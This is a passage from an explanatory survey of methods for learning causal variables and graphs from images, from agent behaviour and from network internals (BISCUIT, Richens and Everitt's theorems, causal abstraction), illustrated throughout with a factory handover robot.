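The second test used CausalWorld, a simulator in which a three-fingered robot handles a cube. The variables were the state of the cube, the colours of the fingertips and the friction of three surfaces, which the simulator displayed as colours. The method received the angles of the finger motors as the robot's action. The third test used iTHOR, a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, such as whether the microwave was on and where the plate was. In iTHOR, an action was a click on an object in the image.

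The table compares BISCUIT with three earlier methods. The first number in each cell is the average R² between each true variable and its matching recovered variable, where 1 is perfect. The second is the average of each true variable's highest R² with any other recovered variable, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | CausalWorld | iTHOR kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| iVAE | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| LEAP | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.45 |
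| DMS | 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.40 |
| BISCUIT | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.15 |

BISCUIT's margin over earlier methods in CausalWorld probably exaggerates the value of its theory. The earlier methods failed to reproduce the robot's arms and the cube in their reconstructed images, and Lippe and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of tuning might have improved them. BISCUIT avoided this difficulty because it learned to compress images in one stage and separated the variables in another. The kitchen comparison is more convincing because the other methods mostly reconstructed those images well but still mixed up the variables.

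Recovering the switches was harder than recovering the variables. Slides for *BISCUIT* give F1 scores, which combine the rates of missed and false detections, for each switch in CausalWorld. The scores were 93 to 97 per cent for the three kinds of friction, 72 per cent for the cube and 45 to 50 per cent for the fingertip colours. Lippe and colleagues attribute most of the errors to switches that came on a frame too early, and note that collisions occur in only about 5 per cent of frames.

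In the kitchen, BISCUIT failed to separate the egg from the plate. The two can't be in the same place, and the agent can hold only one of them at a time, so their positions are strongly correlated. A glove and the hand inside it would be a worse case at the bench, because if everything the robot does to one it also does to the other, they have the same interaction pattern and the theorem no longer applies. The recovered variable might then be the glove, the hand or some mixture, so a worker couldn't use it to find out whether bare hands would work.

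Lippe and colleagues also intervened on the recovered variables. They replaced one image's numbers for the stove and the microwave with those from another image and generated a new picture. It showed a lit stove with a raw egg in the pan. This scene never occurs in the simulator, where the egg cooks the instant the stove comes on. The stove and the egg were therefore separate enough in the representation to change one without changing the other, which an internal causal variable requires.

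### Choosing the graph with the fewest arrows

Another approach, proposed in the master's thesis *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021), is to learn the features and the graph together, preferring features that allow a graph with as few arrows as possible. The aim is to make the graph useful for explanation, because if every feature depended on every other, an account of what an action does would have to list them all.

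The system has three parts. One network turns the image into features f. A second predicts the next value of each feature from a selection of current features and actions:

f_i(t + 1) = F_i(B_i ⊙ [f(t), a(t)])

where B_i is a row of noughts and ones that switches each possible cause off or on, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A third network has to reconstruct the image or the reward from the features. Without it, the first network could output constants, which are very easy to predict and contain no information. Training then minimises the number of ones in all the B_i while it keeps the prediction errors below set limits.

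In a simple grid world, the program found two features corresponding to the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and connected the left and right actions to one and the up and down actions to the other. A game with five counters, in which each action adds 1 to one counter, was a more revealing test. Volodin displayed the counters as digits and shuffled the pixels into a fixed but meaningless order. He expected a graph with 24 arrows and got a smaller one. In place of one counter, the program found a feature that tracked the number of steps since the game began (R² = 0.989). Since each step adds 1 to some counter, the number of steps is the sum of all five, and subtracting the other four from it gives the missing counter. Whether the game had ended depended only on the step count.

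Volodin regards this graph as correct and simpler than his own, and it is both as a description of how the game develops. But the program did not recover the counters by Lippe and colleagues' definition, because the step count combines all five. The same preference for few arrows would choose the wrong model at the bench, where a model with the worker's position and reach needs no arrow and a model with the two positions needs one. Sparsity gives a compact description, but it may not be possible to change the parts of that description separately.

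Volodin proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. He reports that the method's search sometimes got stuck with too many arrows, even in a small test. It is also unclear whether robots' worlds are sparse. *Dynamic Sparsity*, by Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, challenges the common assumption that each future variable in a robot benchmark depends on only a few current ones.

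### Real light and a real camera

All of these tests used simulated images. Gamella and colleagues built a test from real ones, using an optical bench instead of a robot. The bench is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarizing filters in the middle, and a camera and light sensors. Five settings determine the image: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters choose these settings, so they know the true values. They also confirmed that the images contain enough information to recover all five settings, by training an ordinary network with the correct answers.

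They gave the method of Buchholz and colleagues 60,000 images, 10,000 with no intervention and 10,000 with an intervention on each of the five settings. They also ran it on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. On the simulated images, the average correlation between true and recovered variables was 0.891, and the recovered graph differed from the true one by 2 arrows. On the real images, the correlation fell to 0.285 and the graph was wrong by an average of 7.6 arrows, although five variables form only ten pairs. Five runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs.

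Gamella and colleagues attribute this collapse to noise. The method assumes that the same settings always give the same image, but the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own errors, so the image can vary. A factory camera would have the same problem.

Noise doesn't explain the other two failures. CITRIS, an earlier method by Lippe and colleagues that requires the target of each intervention as input, scored an R² of 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data, where 1 would be perfect. A third method compares different views of the same scene, such as an image and a sensor reading. It recovered the colours of the lamp but not the angles of the filters, even though one of its views was an almost exact measurement of the angle. It did about equally badly on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues could not establish why, and they don't rule out that a different architecture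 or more data would have helped. They also left out the step Lippe and colleagues had used to select the best CITRIS model, because it requires the true values of the variables, which nobody would have in practice.

The theorems concern unlimited data and perfect training, so these results do not refute them. The test did not include BISCUIT, so it did not measure how well BISCUIT works on real images. But the tunnel is far simpler than a bench with a worker at it, and failures there are a good reason not to treat a high score in a simulator as evidence of how a method will perform in a factory.

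### From images to a trained network

Explaining an agent requires variables from inside its own network. The theorems don't require the observations to be pixels, so a researcher could let X be the list of numbers in one of the network's layers and look for the causal variables behind it. One version of BISCUIT does something similar. It trains one network to compress and reconstruct images, then a second, invertible network to transform the compressed numbers into causal variables. But the first network was trained to reproduce images, and an agent's network may keep much less information. If a layer of the handover robot's network kept information about the glove but none about the lamp, nobody could recover the lamp from that layer. This would be useful to know, because later layers could then respond to the lamp only if information about it reached them by another route.

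A network is in some ways easier to experiment on than a workplace. Researchers can change any internal number directly, repeat the same input exactly and avoid camera noise. But the theorems require interventions on single causal variables, and changing one unit may alter several variables at once, because features can share units. To intervene on "glove in view" alone, a researcher would already have to know which combination of units represents it. Researchers often look for such combinations with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a layer's activity into a large set of rarely active features. Each proposed feature still needs a causal test.

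### Can anyone check the assumptions at work?

Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, raise an objection to this whole line of research: identifiability may not hold in many real situations, and people often can't verify the assumptions behind it. Each new setting also tends to need its own assumptions, which is awkward for a robot that has to work in many places.

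The handover bench illustrates this. BISCUIT assumes that an image determines every variable, but a crate can hide the glove, and the worker's readiness is not visible. It also assumes that the robot interacts with each variable in a distinct pattern, but this robot only holds or releases parts and never touches the lamp or the crate. Finally, it assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which an engineer might not be able to confirm even after inspecting the bench for weeks.

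Gupta and colleagues reply that a robot can supplement theory by acting, in a simulator or in the real world, and comparing the result with its predictions. They want such tests to become the main way of judging causal models for robots. In *From Robot Learning to Robot Understanding*, Stocking, Gopnik and Tomlin (2021) take a similar view of an earlier step. They say the main difficulty is proposing good candidate graphs when nobody knows in advance which features of the environment matter, and they expect robotics to help solve this because robots can intervene.

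Recent work makes the reply more specific, at least when the variables are already known. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* that a set of interventions is enough to identify a graph if, for every arrow, at least one intervention targets exactly one of the two variables it connects. For L → R → G, an experimenter could identify both arrows by setting the worker's readiness, which is hardly possible, or by switching the lamp in one experiment and placing the glove in another. Their agent looks for interventions where it is most uncertain about the arrows. It also allows for arrows that are present only in some circumstances. For example, pushing a door opens it only if the door is unlocked, just as readiness brings the glove into view only if no crate is in the way.

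Zhao and colleagues tested the agent in simulation. In one task with unfamiliar states, it predicted outcomes correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a version that did not check its arrows by intervening. In another task, however, the version without checks did slightly better (50.6 against 49.8 per cent). The results also varied a lot between runs.

However, good predictions don't guarantee a correct graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) provides direct evidence of this. Ghosh recorded simulated agents in coordination tasks and made them choose at random in a fraction σ of their decisions, so that their actions no longer depended entirely on their hidden intentions. As σ increased, the recovered graph became more accurate and the model better predicted what would happen under new behaviour. Across 1,240 trained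 models, better graphs went with better predictions, but σ was a common cause of both. Among models with the same σ, the association disappeared, and a model with no graph predicted just as well from the same data. The graph did help when the agents saw only part of the scene or faced a new layout, while a corrupted graph was worse than none.

Random actions are also riskier on a real robot than in a simulator. With σ at 0.1, the handover robot would ignore the glove in one decision out of ten, and some of those decisions would drop a gearbox in front of a worker who wasn't ready. Gupta and colleagues also concede that experiments may be too coarse to expose every spurious relationship.

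What a robot can learn by acting therefore depends on which actions it can take. Suppose the handover robot can ask the worker to move along the bench, and does so a thousand times to test the model with no arrow between position and reach. The glove follows the worker every time, as the model predicts. The robot would find the mistake only if somebody hung the glove on a hook, so that it no longer moved with the worker.

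## Recovering a causal graph from what the agent does

The methods described so far look for causal variables in images or in the numbers inside a network. Another approach uses only the agent's behavior. An experimenter changes the agent's situation, tells it about the change, and records what it does. If the agent copes well with enough different changes, the causal graph of its surroundings can be worked out from its choices. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem to this effect in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

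### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt describe a task with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with two special nodes. One is the decision, which the agent makes according to its policy. The other is the utility, the score the agent tries to maximise. In the handover, the decision is H, whether to release the part. Suppose releasing it has a utility of 1 if the worker is ready and −2 if not, and waiting has a utility of 0. The lamp, the worker's readiness and the glove are ordinary variables of the environment. The agent's regret is the average utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own.

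The experimenter may change the environment through local interventions, which apply a fixed rule to one variable regardless of the values of the others, such as switching the lamp on or moving an object 10 cm to the left. Making the glove follow the lamp is not local, because it presupposes that no arrow runs from the glove to the lamp. The experimenter may also hide some of the agent's inputs, which Richens and Everitt call masking, or mix two interventions by applying one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q.

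The theorem makes two assumptions about the task. First, the agent's action must not influence the environmental variables that determine its utility. This holds at the bench if the worker's readiness is settled before the robot lets go, but fails if workers get ready because they see the arm move. Second, the best policy must depend on what the environment is like. If dropping a part had no penalty, the robot could always let go, and we could learn nothing about the worker from its behaviour.

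The agent also knows which intervention is in force, and it has to respond without retraining. Richens and Everitt point out that this knowledge makes their conclusion stronger. Adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so an agent that can adapt to an unknown change needs at least as much knowledge.

Their first theorem covers perfect agents. For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects utility. This includes variables such as the glove, which affects utility only through the robot's decision. "Almost all" excludes tasks with an exact coincidence in their numbers. For example, if one variable changes how widely a payoff varies but not its average, the best decision stays the same whatever that variable's value, so nobody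 can detect the variable from the agent's choices.

### Finding the flip point

The proof is a procedure that an experimenter could follow. In the handover example, the experimenter first masks the robot's camera so that it can't see the glove or the lamp. The experimenter then tells the robot that, with probability q, somebody has made sure that the worker is ready, and that otherwise somebody has switched the lamp on and the worker has reacted to it as usual.

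Let p stand for P(R = 1 | do(L = 1)), the probability that switching on the lamp leads to a ready worker. The overall probability that the worker is ready is then

r = q + (1 − q)p

Releasing the part pays r − 2(1 − r) = 3r − 2 on average, and waiting pays 0. A perfect robot therefore releases when r is above 2/3 and waits when it is below. As the experimenter raises q from 0 to 1, the robot's choice flips from waiting to releasing at the point where r equals 2/3. Solving for p gives

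p = (2 − 3q) / (3(1 − q))

Suppose the choice flips at q = 1/3. Then p is 1/2, so the worker is ready half the time when the lamp is lit. The experimenter repeats the trial with the lamp switched off, and the choice now flips at q = 0.6, so the probability that the worker is ready is 1/6. Setting the lamp changes this probability, so there must be a causal path from L to R.

A third trial leaves the lamp on its usual schedule. If the flip comes at q = 1/2, the worker is ready one third of the time. Given the other two results, the lamp must then be on half the time.

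The robot may never switch if p is too high. If the worker is ready 80 per cent of the time when the lamp is on, the robot releases even at q = 0. The experimenter then makes the worker unready with probability q instead, and the robot switches from releasing to waiting at q = 1/6, where the probability that the worker is ready falls to (5/6) × 0.8 = 2/3. The second assumption guarantees that some such alternative exists.

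To find out whether the lamp affects readiness directly, the experimenter has to switch the lamp while holding the other variables fixed, which here means keeping the glove either on or off the hook. If the flip point still depends on the lamp, the path doesn't run through the glove, and the graph gets an arrow from L to R.

The glove itself requires a different trial, because it affects the utility only through what the robot sees. The experimenter unmasks the glove and nothing else. With probability q, the worker is unready and a spare glove hangs on the hook. Otherwise, the worker is ready and shows a glove or doesn't, as usual. When the robot sees a glove, it has to weigh the two possibilities. If a ready worker shows the glove with probability g, the two balance when

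(1 − q)g = 2q

A flip at q = 2/7 therefore means g is 80 per cent. A similar trial with an unready worker gives the rate for unready workers. If the two rates differ, there is an arrow from R to G.

In general, the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards to their causes. The experimenter watches only the decision. This could be useful when a variable is hidden but people can still influence it. Richens and Everitt give the example of two diseases that nobody can observe directly but that treatments can cure. By curing one and watching how a good doctor's use of pain relief changes, an observer could learn how the two diseases are related.

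The theorem applies only to a robot that can take in a description of the situation and act on it. The handover robot from the earlier examples can't do this. It releases a part when its camera shows a glove, and with the camera masked it waits at every value of q, even when somebody tells it that the worker is certainly ready. Because its decision never changes, the experimenter learns nothing about the lamp.

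### What regret does to the graph

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt prove a second theorem for agents whose regret never exceeds some limit δ. The experimenter can still recover an approximate causal model. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and its graph may lack arrows for weak effects. The graph contains no false arrows, because the procedure draws an arrow only when the error ranges of two estimates don't overlap.

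At the bench, a robot with a regret of up to 0.1 might flip a little early or late. With the lamp on, it could flip anywhere between q = 0.27 and q = 0.40 instead of at exactly 1/3, so the experimenter's estimate of p could be between 44 and 55 per cent. With the lamp off, the estimate could be between 7 and 24 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so the experimenter can establish the arrow from lamp to readiness. With a regret of up to 0.3, the ranges widen to 29 to 62 per cent with the lamp on and 0 to 36 per cent with it off. The two trials could then give the same estimate, and the experimenter would have to leave the arrow out.

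Conversely, a third theorem shows that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out policies with low regret. Together, the theorems imply that knowing policies with low regret under all these changes is equivalent to knowing an approximate causal model.

Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, X and Y, and an agent choosing between two decisions. The procedure had to find whether X caused Y or Y caused X, and the probabilities involved. It found the correct graph in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, when the regret limit was 30 per cent of the difference in average utility between the two decisions.

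This test was easier because it involved no trained agents. The program calculated the best decision in each case and, whenever the worse decision was also within the limit, picked between the two at random. Random errors tend to even out over many trials. A trained robot is more likely to make the same error every time, such as treating any patch of yellow as a glove, and repeating the trial doesn't remove that error. The environments were also very small, with only two graphs to choose between.

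### Robots that change their surroundings

The assumption that actions don't influence the environment rules out most of what robots do. An arm that moves towards the worker may prompt them to get ready, and a robot that clears away a crate changes what it will see next. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this assumption, because it mainly simplified their proofs.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that an agent that adapts to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model, even when its own actions affect the environment. Their motivating example is a robot that handles tools, moves around and transforms products in an industrial plant. They also give an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from the agent's choices, which can use anything the experimenter already knows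 about the graph. This would help at the bench, where everyone knows that the lamp affects the worker and not the reverse.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also consider several agents in one environment. They identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the other agents. They extend the results to agents that make a series of decisions without seeing the whole state of the world, as a robot with one camera usually must. However, their algorithm queries optimal policies, which a robot on a factory floor won't have.

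Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goal and keep the environment fixed. Their paper addresses a long-running dispute in robotics over whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model. Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, whether or not its designers gave it a model.

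The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may be told to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, a competent robot will look for the engineer, so its choice is evidence about how likely the repair is to work.

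We can estimate a probability from many choices of this kind. Suppose a robot is about to attempt the same grip ten times and must commit in advance to one of two outcomes, either at most k successes or more than k. If it picks "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards, the grip probably works about 70 per cent of the time. More attempts would give a finer estimate, so longer goals are more informative.

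Let δ now stand for how far the agent falls short, so that it achieves every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in each extracted probability P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, the estimate from a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps is off by at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one gives the same bound if its goals have 201 steps. The bound is less useful for rare events. If the robot drops a part in 1 per cent of handovers, the estimate from the first agent could be anywhere from 0 to about 3 per cent. Richens and colleagues say that an imperfect agent need not have learned about such unlikely transitions at all, although these may be the ones a coworker most wants to know about.

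The agents used to test the extraction were trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This result is more encouraging than the test on 1,000 environments, because these agents learned from experience and their errors came from that learning.

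The result has gaps that matter in practice. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be met immediately after the agent's first action, an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities, even from a perfect agent's behaviour. A robot that only ever tries to complete the current handover comes close to this case.

The other gap is the direction of arrows between variables at the same moment. The transition probabilities describe how one state follows another, and when X and Y change together, almost any set of these probabilities fits both X → Y and X ← Y. For example, an experimenter could extract how the worker's position and the glove's position in the same camera frame are likely to change together, but not that moving the worker moves the glove. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing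 new goals in a familiar one.

### Questions in the user's vocabulary

A third line of work is somewhat less general but produces results that a user can read immediately. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a program that queries an agent whose inner workings are unknown. The user supplies a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the truck is at this location", and the agent supplies the names of its actions. The program gives the agent a starting state and a plan. The agent then runs the plan in a simulator and reports how many steps it completed and what state it ended in.

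The program uses the answers to work out which conditions must hold before the agent can perform each action, and which conditions the action changes. For example, if a delivery robot has carried only blue crates, somebody watching it might conclude that a crate has to be blue. The program can find out by asking about a crate of another colour.

Verma and Srivastava prove that the resulting model is sound and complete, meaning it contains all the causal relationships in the agent's true model and no others. They ran the program on agents from ten standard planning problems. The simplest, with 5 possible conditions and 3 actions, took 17 queries. The largest, based on the card game FreeCell, took 535 queries for 100 conditions and 10 actions. They compared the program with FAMA, which learns from recordings of actions. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy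 kept rising and falling as it picked up spurious conditions from the recordings.

Another type of query requires the agent to identify which condition made a plan fail. This takes fewer questions but more work by the agent, which may have to try an action in every possible state before it can answer.

At the bench, the user's vocabulary might include "lamp on", "worker ready" and "glove visible". Suppose the robot's controller rejects a release command unless it detects a glove. The program would list "glove visible" as a condition for releasing and leave out the other two. This result is close to the decision graph and already uses the worker's words. If the controller accepted every release command, the program would find no such condition. It would learn what the robot can do on request, which may differ from what the robot does on its own.

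The guarantee requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that the program can observe the whole state, and that the agent does not change during questioning. The user's vocabulary must also be adequate. If it left out the glove, two trials that looked identical in the user's terms could end differently, and no model in those terms would be correct. For two simulated environments that reported their states as pictures, Verma and Srivastava had to write classifiers to recognise each condition. Those classifiers are far simpler than any that could recognise whether a worker is ready.

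### How far the promise of an interpretable model holds

Richens and Everitt conclude from their theorems that if a controller is capable and robust enough, "we can always extract an interpretable causal model" of the system it controls. They present this as an answer to the common worry that machine learning can make predictions without helping people understand what is being predicted. AlphaFold, for example, predicts how proteins fold but has not improved scientists' understanding of the underlying biochemistry. Extracting a causal model might provide some of that understanding.

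The model is interpretable largely because the experimenter begins with interpretable variables. The procedure takes the list of variables as given, and each intervention acts on one of them. At the bench, somebody already had to know to change the lamp, the worker's readiness and the glove. The procedure therefore leaves open the problem of learning the variables themselves. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, raises the same issue, noting that it is unclear whose variables an extracted model uses. An agent might divide the world into quantities that people have no words for.

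The experimenter also needs to know the agent's utility. The calculations above assumed a penalty of 2 for a dropped part. If the robot had learned a penalty of 4 instead, it would release only when the worker was at least 80 per cent likely to be ready. The same flip points, 1/3 and 0.6, would then imply that the worker is ready 70 per cent of the time with the lamp on and 50 per cent with it off, instead of 50 and 17 per cent. An experimenter who assumed a penalty of 2 would still find the arrow from lamp to readiness, but would get the probabilities badly wrong. Levine notes that behaviour can't determine both the goal and the model without further assumptions, because many pairs of the two produce the same actions.

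This is a serious limitation for trained robots. Engineers know the reward they used in training, but the trained network may not pursue it in new situations. Levine cites experiments in which agents learned a different goal from the intended one.

The method can also require many trials, because finding the causes of a single variable may mean trying every combination of values of the others. With ten variables of two values each, there are up to 512 combinations, and with twenty there can be more than 500,000. Each combination needs its own search for a flip point. The agent also has to perform nearly perfectly in all of these situations, including many that would never arise in a factory, such as a lit lamp with no electricity. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the graph, but they don't establish which part.

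The theorems also assume unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. Levine lists a version with a finite number of experiments as an open problem and suggests starting with diagrams of only two variables. Richens and Everitt leave efficient or scalable algorithms to future work, as do Richens and colleagues. When Levine's survey appeared in September 2026, the number of experiments the method needs was therefore still unknown, even for very simple tasks. The work on a user's vocabulary needed only a few hundred queries, but it achieved this by excluding chance and hidden variables.

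### When the agent is mistaken

The theorems describe the world because they apply only to agents that succeed in it. If a robot has low regret under every intervention, the model its choices imply must be approximately true, and its belief graph agrees with the environment graph on everything that matters to its task. However, a coworker is most likely to need an explanation when the robot has got something wrong.

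Suppose training has left the robot acting as though a lit lamp means an 80 per cent chance that the worker is ready, when the true figure is 50 per cent. The experimenter runs the trial in which somebody makes the worker unready with probability q, sees the robot's decision flip at q = 1/6, and calculates 80 per cent. That figure is wrong for the bench, but it may still correctly describe what the robot's own model contains.

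Richens and colleagues show how to make this second reading precise in their setting. They assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, instead of assuming that it nearly always does as well as possible in the real world. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's model, whether or not that model is correct. The new assumption requires the agent to know less about the world, but it presupposes that the agent has a model and acts consistently on it.

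This presupposition needs separate evidence. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if maximising some utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign such beliefs even to an agent that acts completely at random, which requires no knowledge of the world. "The robot believes that the lamp matters" could therefore be only a convenient summary of the robot's behaviour.

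The flip points alone don't show whether the experimenter has measured the bench or the robot's mistake. To find out, the experimenter has to check how well the robot performs, for example by having it release the part a few hundred times with the lamp on and recording the results. An average payoff of −0.5 would show that the worker is ready only half the time, since 3r − 2 = −0.5 when r = 1/2. But this measures the lamp's effect directly, without needing the robot's judgement. Extraction saves effort only if a limited number of checks can justify trusting the robot in the many situations nobody has checked.

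The comparison is more promising as a way to find mistakes. If the robot's choices imply a probability of 80 per cent and the trials give 50 per cent, an engineer knows which probability to correct. The worker can also learn that the robot relies too much on the lamp, which is more useful than a correct graph of the bench.

### Information that nobody stored

Richens and Everitt call a low-regret policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who knows one can calculate the other. This result is stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that, under the older theorem, even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model.

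But informational equivalence doesn't show that the robot contains anything like a graph. A robot's entire program for the masked-camera trials could be a short table.

| Lamp | Release the part if |
|---|---|
| Switched on | q is above 1/3 |
| Switched off | q is above 0.6 |
| Left alone | q is above 1/2 |

This robot makes the best possible choice in every trial. The experimenter would correctly recover the arrow from lamp to readiness and all the probabilities from its behaviour. Yet the table has no entry for readiness, and nothing else in the program represents it. Suppose the lamp is off, q is 0.35 and the robot waits. The worker is then ready about 46 per cent of the time. The explanation "The lamp is off, so you probably weren't ready" would therefore describe the bench accurately, but the robot only compared 0.35 with 0.6.

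A table is less plausible for a robot that has to cope with hundreds of thousands of combinations. A network of limited size would have little room to store a separate answer for each one, and calculating the answers from a few causal relationships would take much less. This is a good reason to suspect that a very robust agent contains something like a causal model, but it isn't part of the proof. Levine stresses that the theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the model, or whether it does so at all, and Richens and colleagues say the same about whether an agent uses its model to plan.

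Because this method treats the robot as a closed box, it works even if the manufacturer keeps the network secret. But two robots that behave identically can reach their decisions in different ways, and an experimenter cannot tell them apart with trials of this kind. The experimenter would have to change something inside the network to find out whether a robot has a variable for readiness and acts on it.

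## Whether the graph is the one the agent acts on

A network can contain information that it never uses. Suppose an engineer trains a small second network, called a decoder, to read one layer of the handover robot's network and tell whether the lamp is on, and the decoder is right 99 per cent of the time. The lamp is in the camera image, so the layer may carry the lamp's state only because it carries most of the image. The robot could still be releasing parts based on the glove alone. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) points out that a decoder shows whether information is present in a network, but not whether the network's behaviour depends on it.

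To test whether an explanation is faithful to what produced the action, an experimenter has to change the supposed cause inside the network and see whether the action changes. Researchers describe such tests in terms of causal abstraction, a relation in which a small causal model matches a detailed one under corresponding interventions. With N for the network and M for the small graph, the condition that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* is

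τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(M_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the graph, Run gives the resulting values, and τ translates the network's many numbers into the graph's few values. If the graph is an abstraction of the network, intervening on the network and then translating the result with τ gives the same values as applying ω(i) to the graph.

### Copying a value from one scene into another

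Suppose engineers retrain the handover robot to release a part only when a glove is in view and nothing blocks the path to it. The proposed decision graph has a node g for the glove, a node p for a clear path, and the rule H := g AND p. An engineer thinks that a certain group of units holds g. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a test for such claims, the interchange intervention, which works like this:

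1. Run the network on a base scene, such as one with a glove and a clear path. The robot releases the part.
2. Run it on a source scene, such as one with no glove and a blocked path, and record the values of the chosen units.
3. Run the base scene again, but overwrite those units with the recorded values. Let the later layers compute as usual and note the action.
4. Make the same change in the graph. The path keeps its value from the base scene and g takes its value from the source scene, so the graph predicts that the robot will wait. Compare this with what the network did.

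Recorded values have an advantage over invented ones because the network produces them in use. An invented value could push the later layers into a state that never occurs in use.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of trials in which the network and the graph give the same output. Two conditions with two values each make four scenes, and so 12 ordered pairs of different scenes. The table shows what would happen with three groups of units. One group holds g, another holds the result g AND p, which the engineer has mistaken for g, and the last has no effect on the action.

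| Base scene | Source scene | Graph predicts | Units holding g | Units holding the verdict | Idle units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glove, clear | Glove, blocked | Release | Release | Wait | Release |
| Glove, clear | No glove, clear | Wait | Wait | Wait | Release |
| Glove, clear | No glove, blocked | Wait | Wait | Wait | Release |
| No glove, clear | Glove, clear | Release | Release | Release | Wait |
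| No glove, clear | Glove, blocked | Release | Release | Wait | Wait |
| Glove, blocked | Glove, clear | Wait | Wait | Release | Wait |
| No glove, blocked | Glove, clear | Wait | Wait | Release | Wait |

In the other five pairs, the graph predicts waiting and the robot waits whichever units the engineer copies. The units that hold g therefore agree with the graph in all 12 pairs. The units that hold the verdict agree in 8, or 67 per cent, and so do the idle units. That score does not by itself show partial success, because the robot waits in most scenes anyway and even units that do nothing can reach it. The four pairs in which the graph predicts a change of action are more informative. The idle units get none of these right and the verdict units get three.

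Geiger and colleagues describe a larger case in which a network sees two pairs of shapes and must decide whether the pairs either both match or both differ. The obvious graph has one node for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. With three possible shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for interventions on each node and 531,441 for interventions on both. They built one network by hand to follow the graph and checked that it does under all of these interventions.

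A network that learned the same task from examples was harder to match. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no sets of its units corresponded to the two nodes, but that the nodes appeared once the researchers rotated the axes along which they measured a layer's activity. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose two units hold the glove and the path, tilted by 20 degrees:

y1 = 0.94g + 0.34p  
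y2 = −0.34g + 0.94p

When there is a glove and the path is clear, the two units have values of 1.28 and 0.60. If an experimenter replaces the first value with 0, its value when there is no glove and the path is blocked, the later layers will recover −0.20 for the glove and 0.56 for the path. No scene produces either value. If the experimenter instead rotates the two unit values back by 20 degrees, replaces the glove value and then reapplies the rotation, only the glove value changes.

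Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it through training. It adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs after each swap match the graph's predictions as often as possible. The engineer then measures the score on pairs not used in training. This is efficient, but the graph under test partly determines where in the network the method looks.

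### Graphs over learned features

Distributed alignment search starts from a graph that somebody has already proposed. A sparse autoencoder needs no such proposal to find its features. It rewrites the activity x of a layer as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Each d is a direction across many units, each f is the strength of one feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error in the sum and penalizes the total of the strengths, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. In the handover robot, one feature might be active for yellow cloth and another for the edge of a crate. An experimenter can set the yellow-cloth feature to zero and see whether the robot still lets go.

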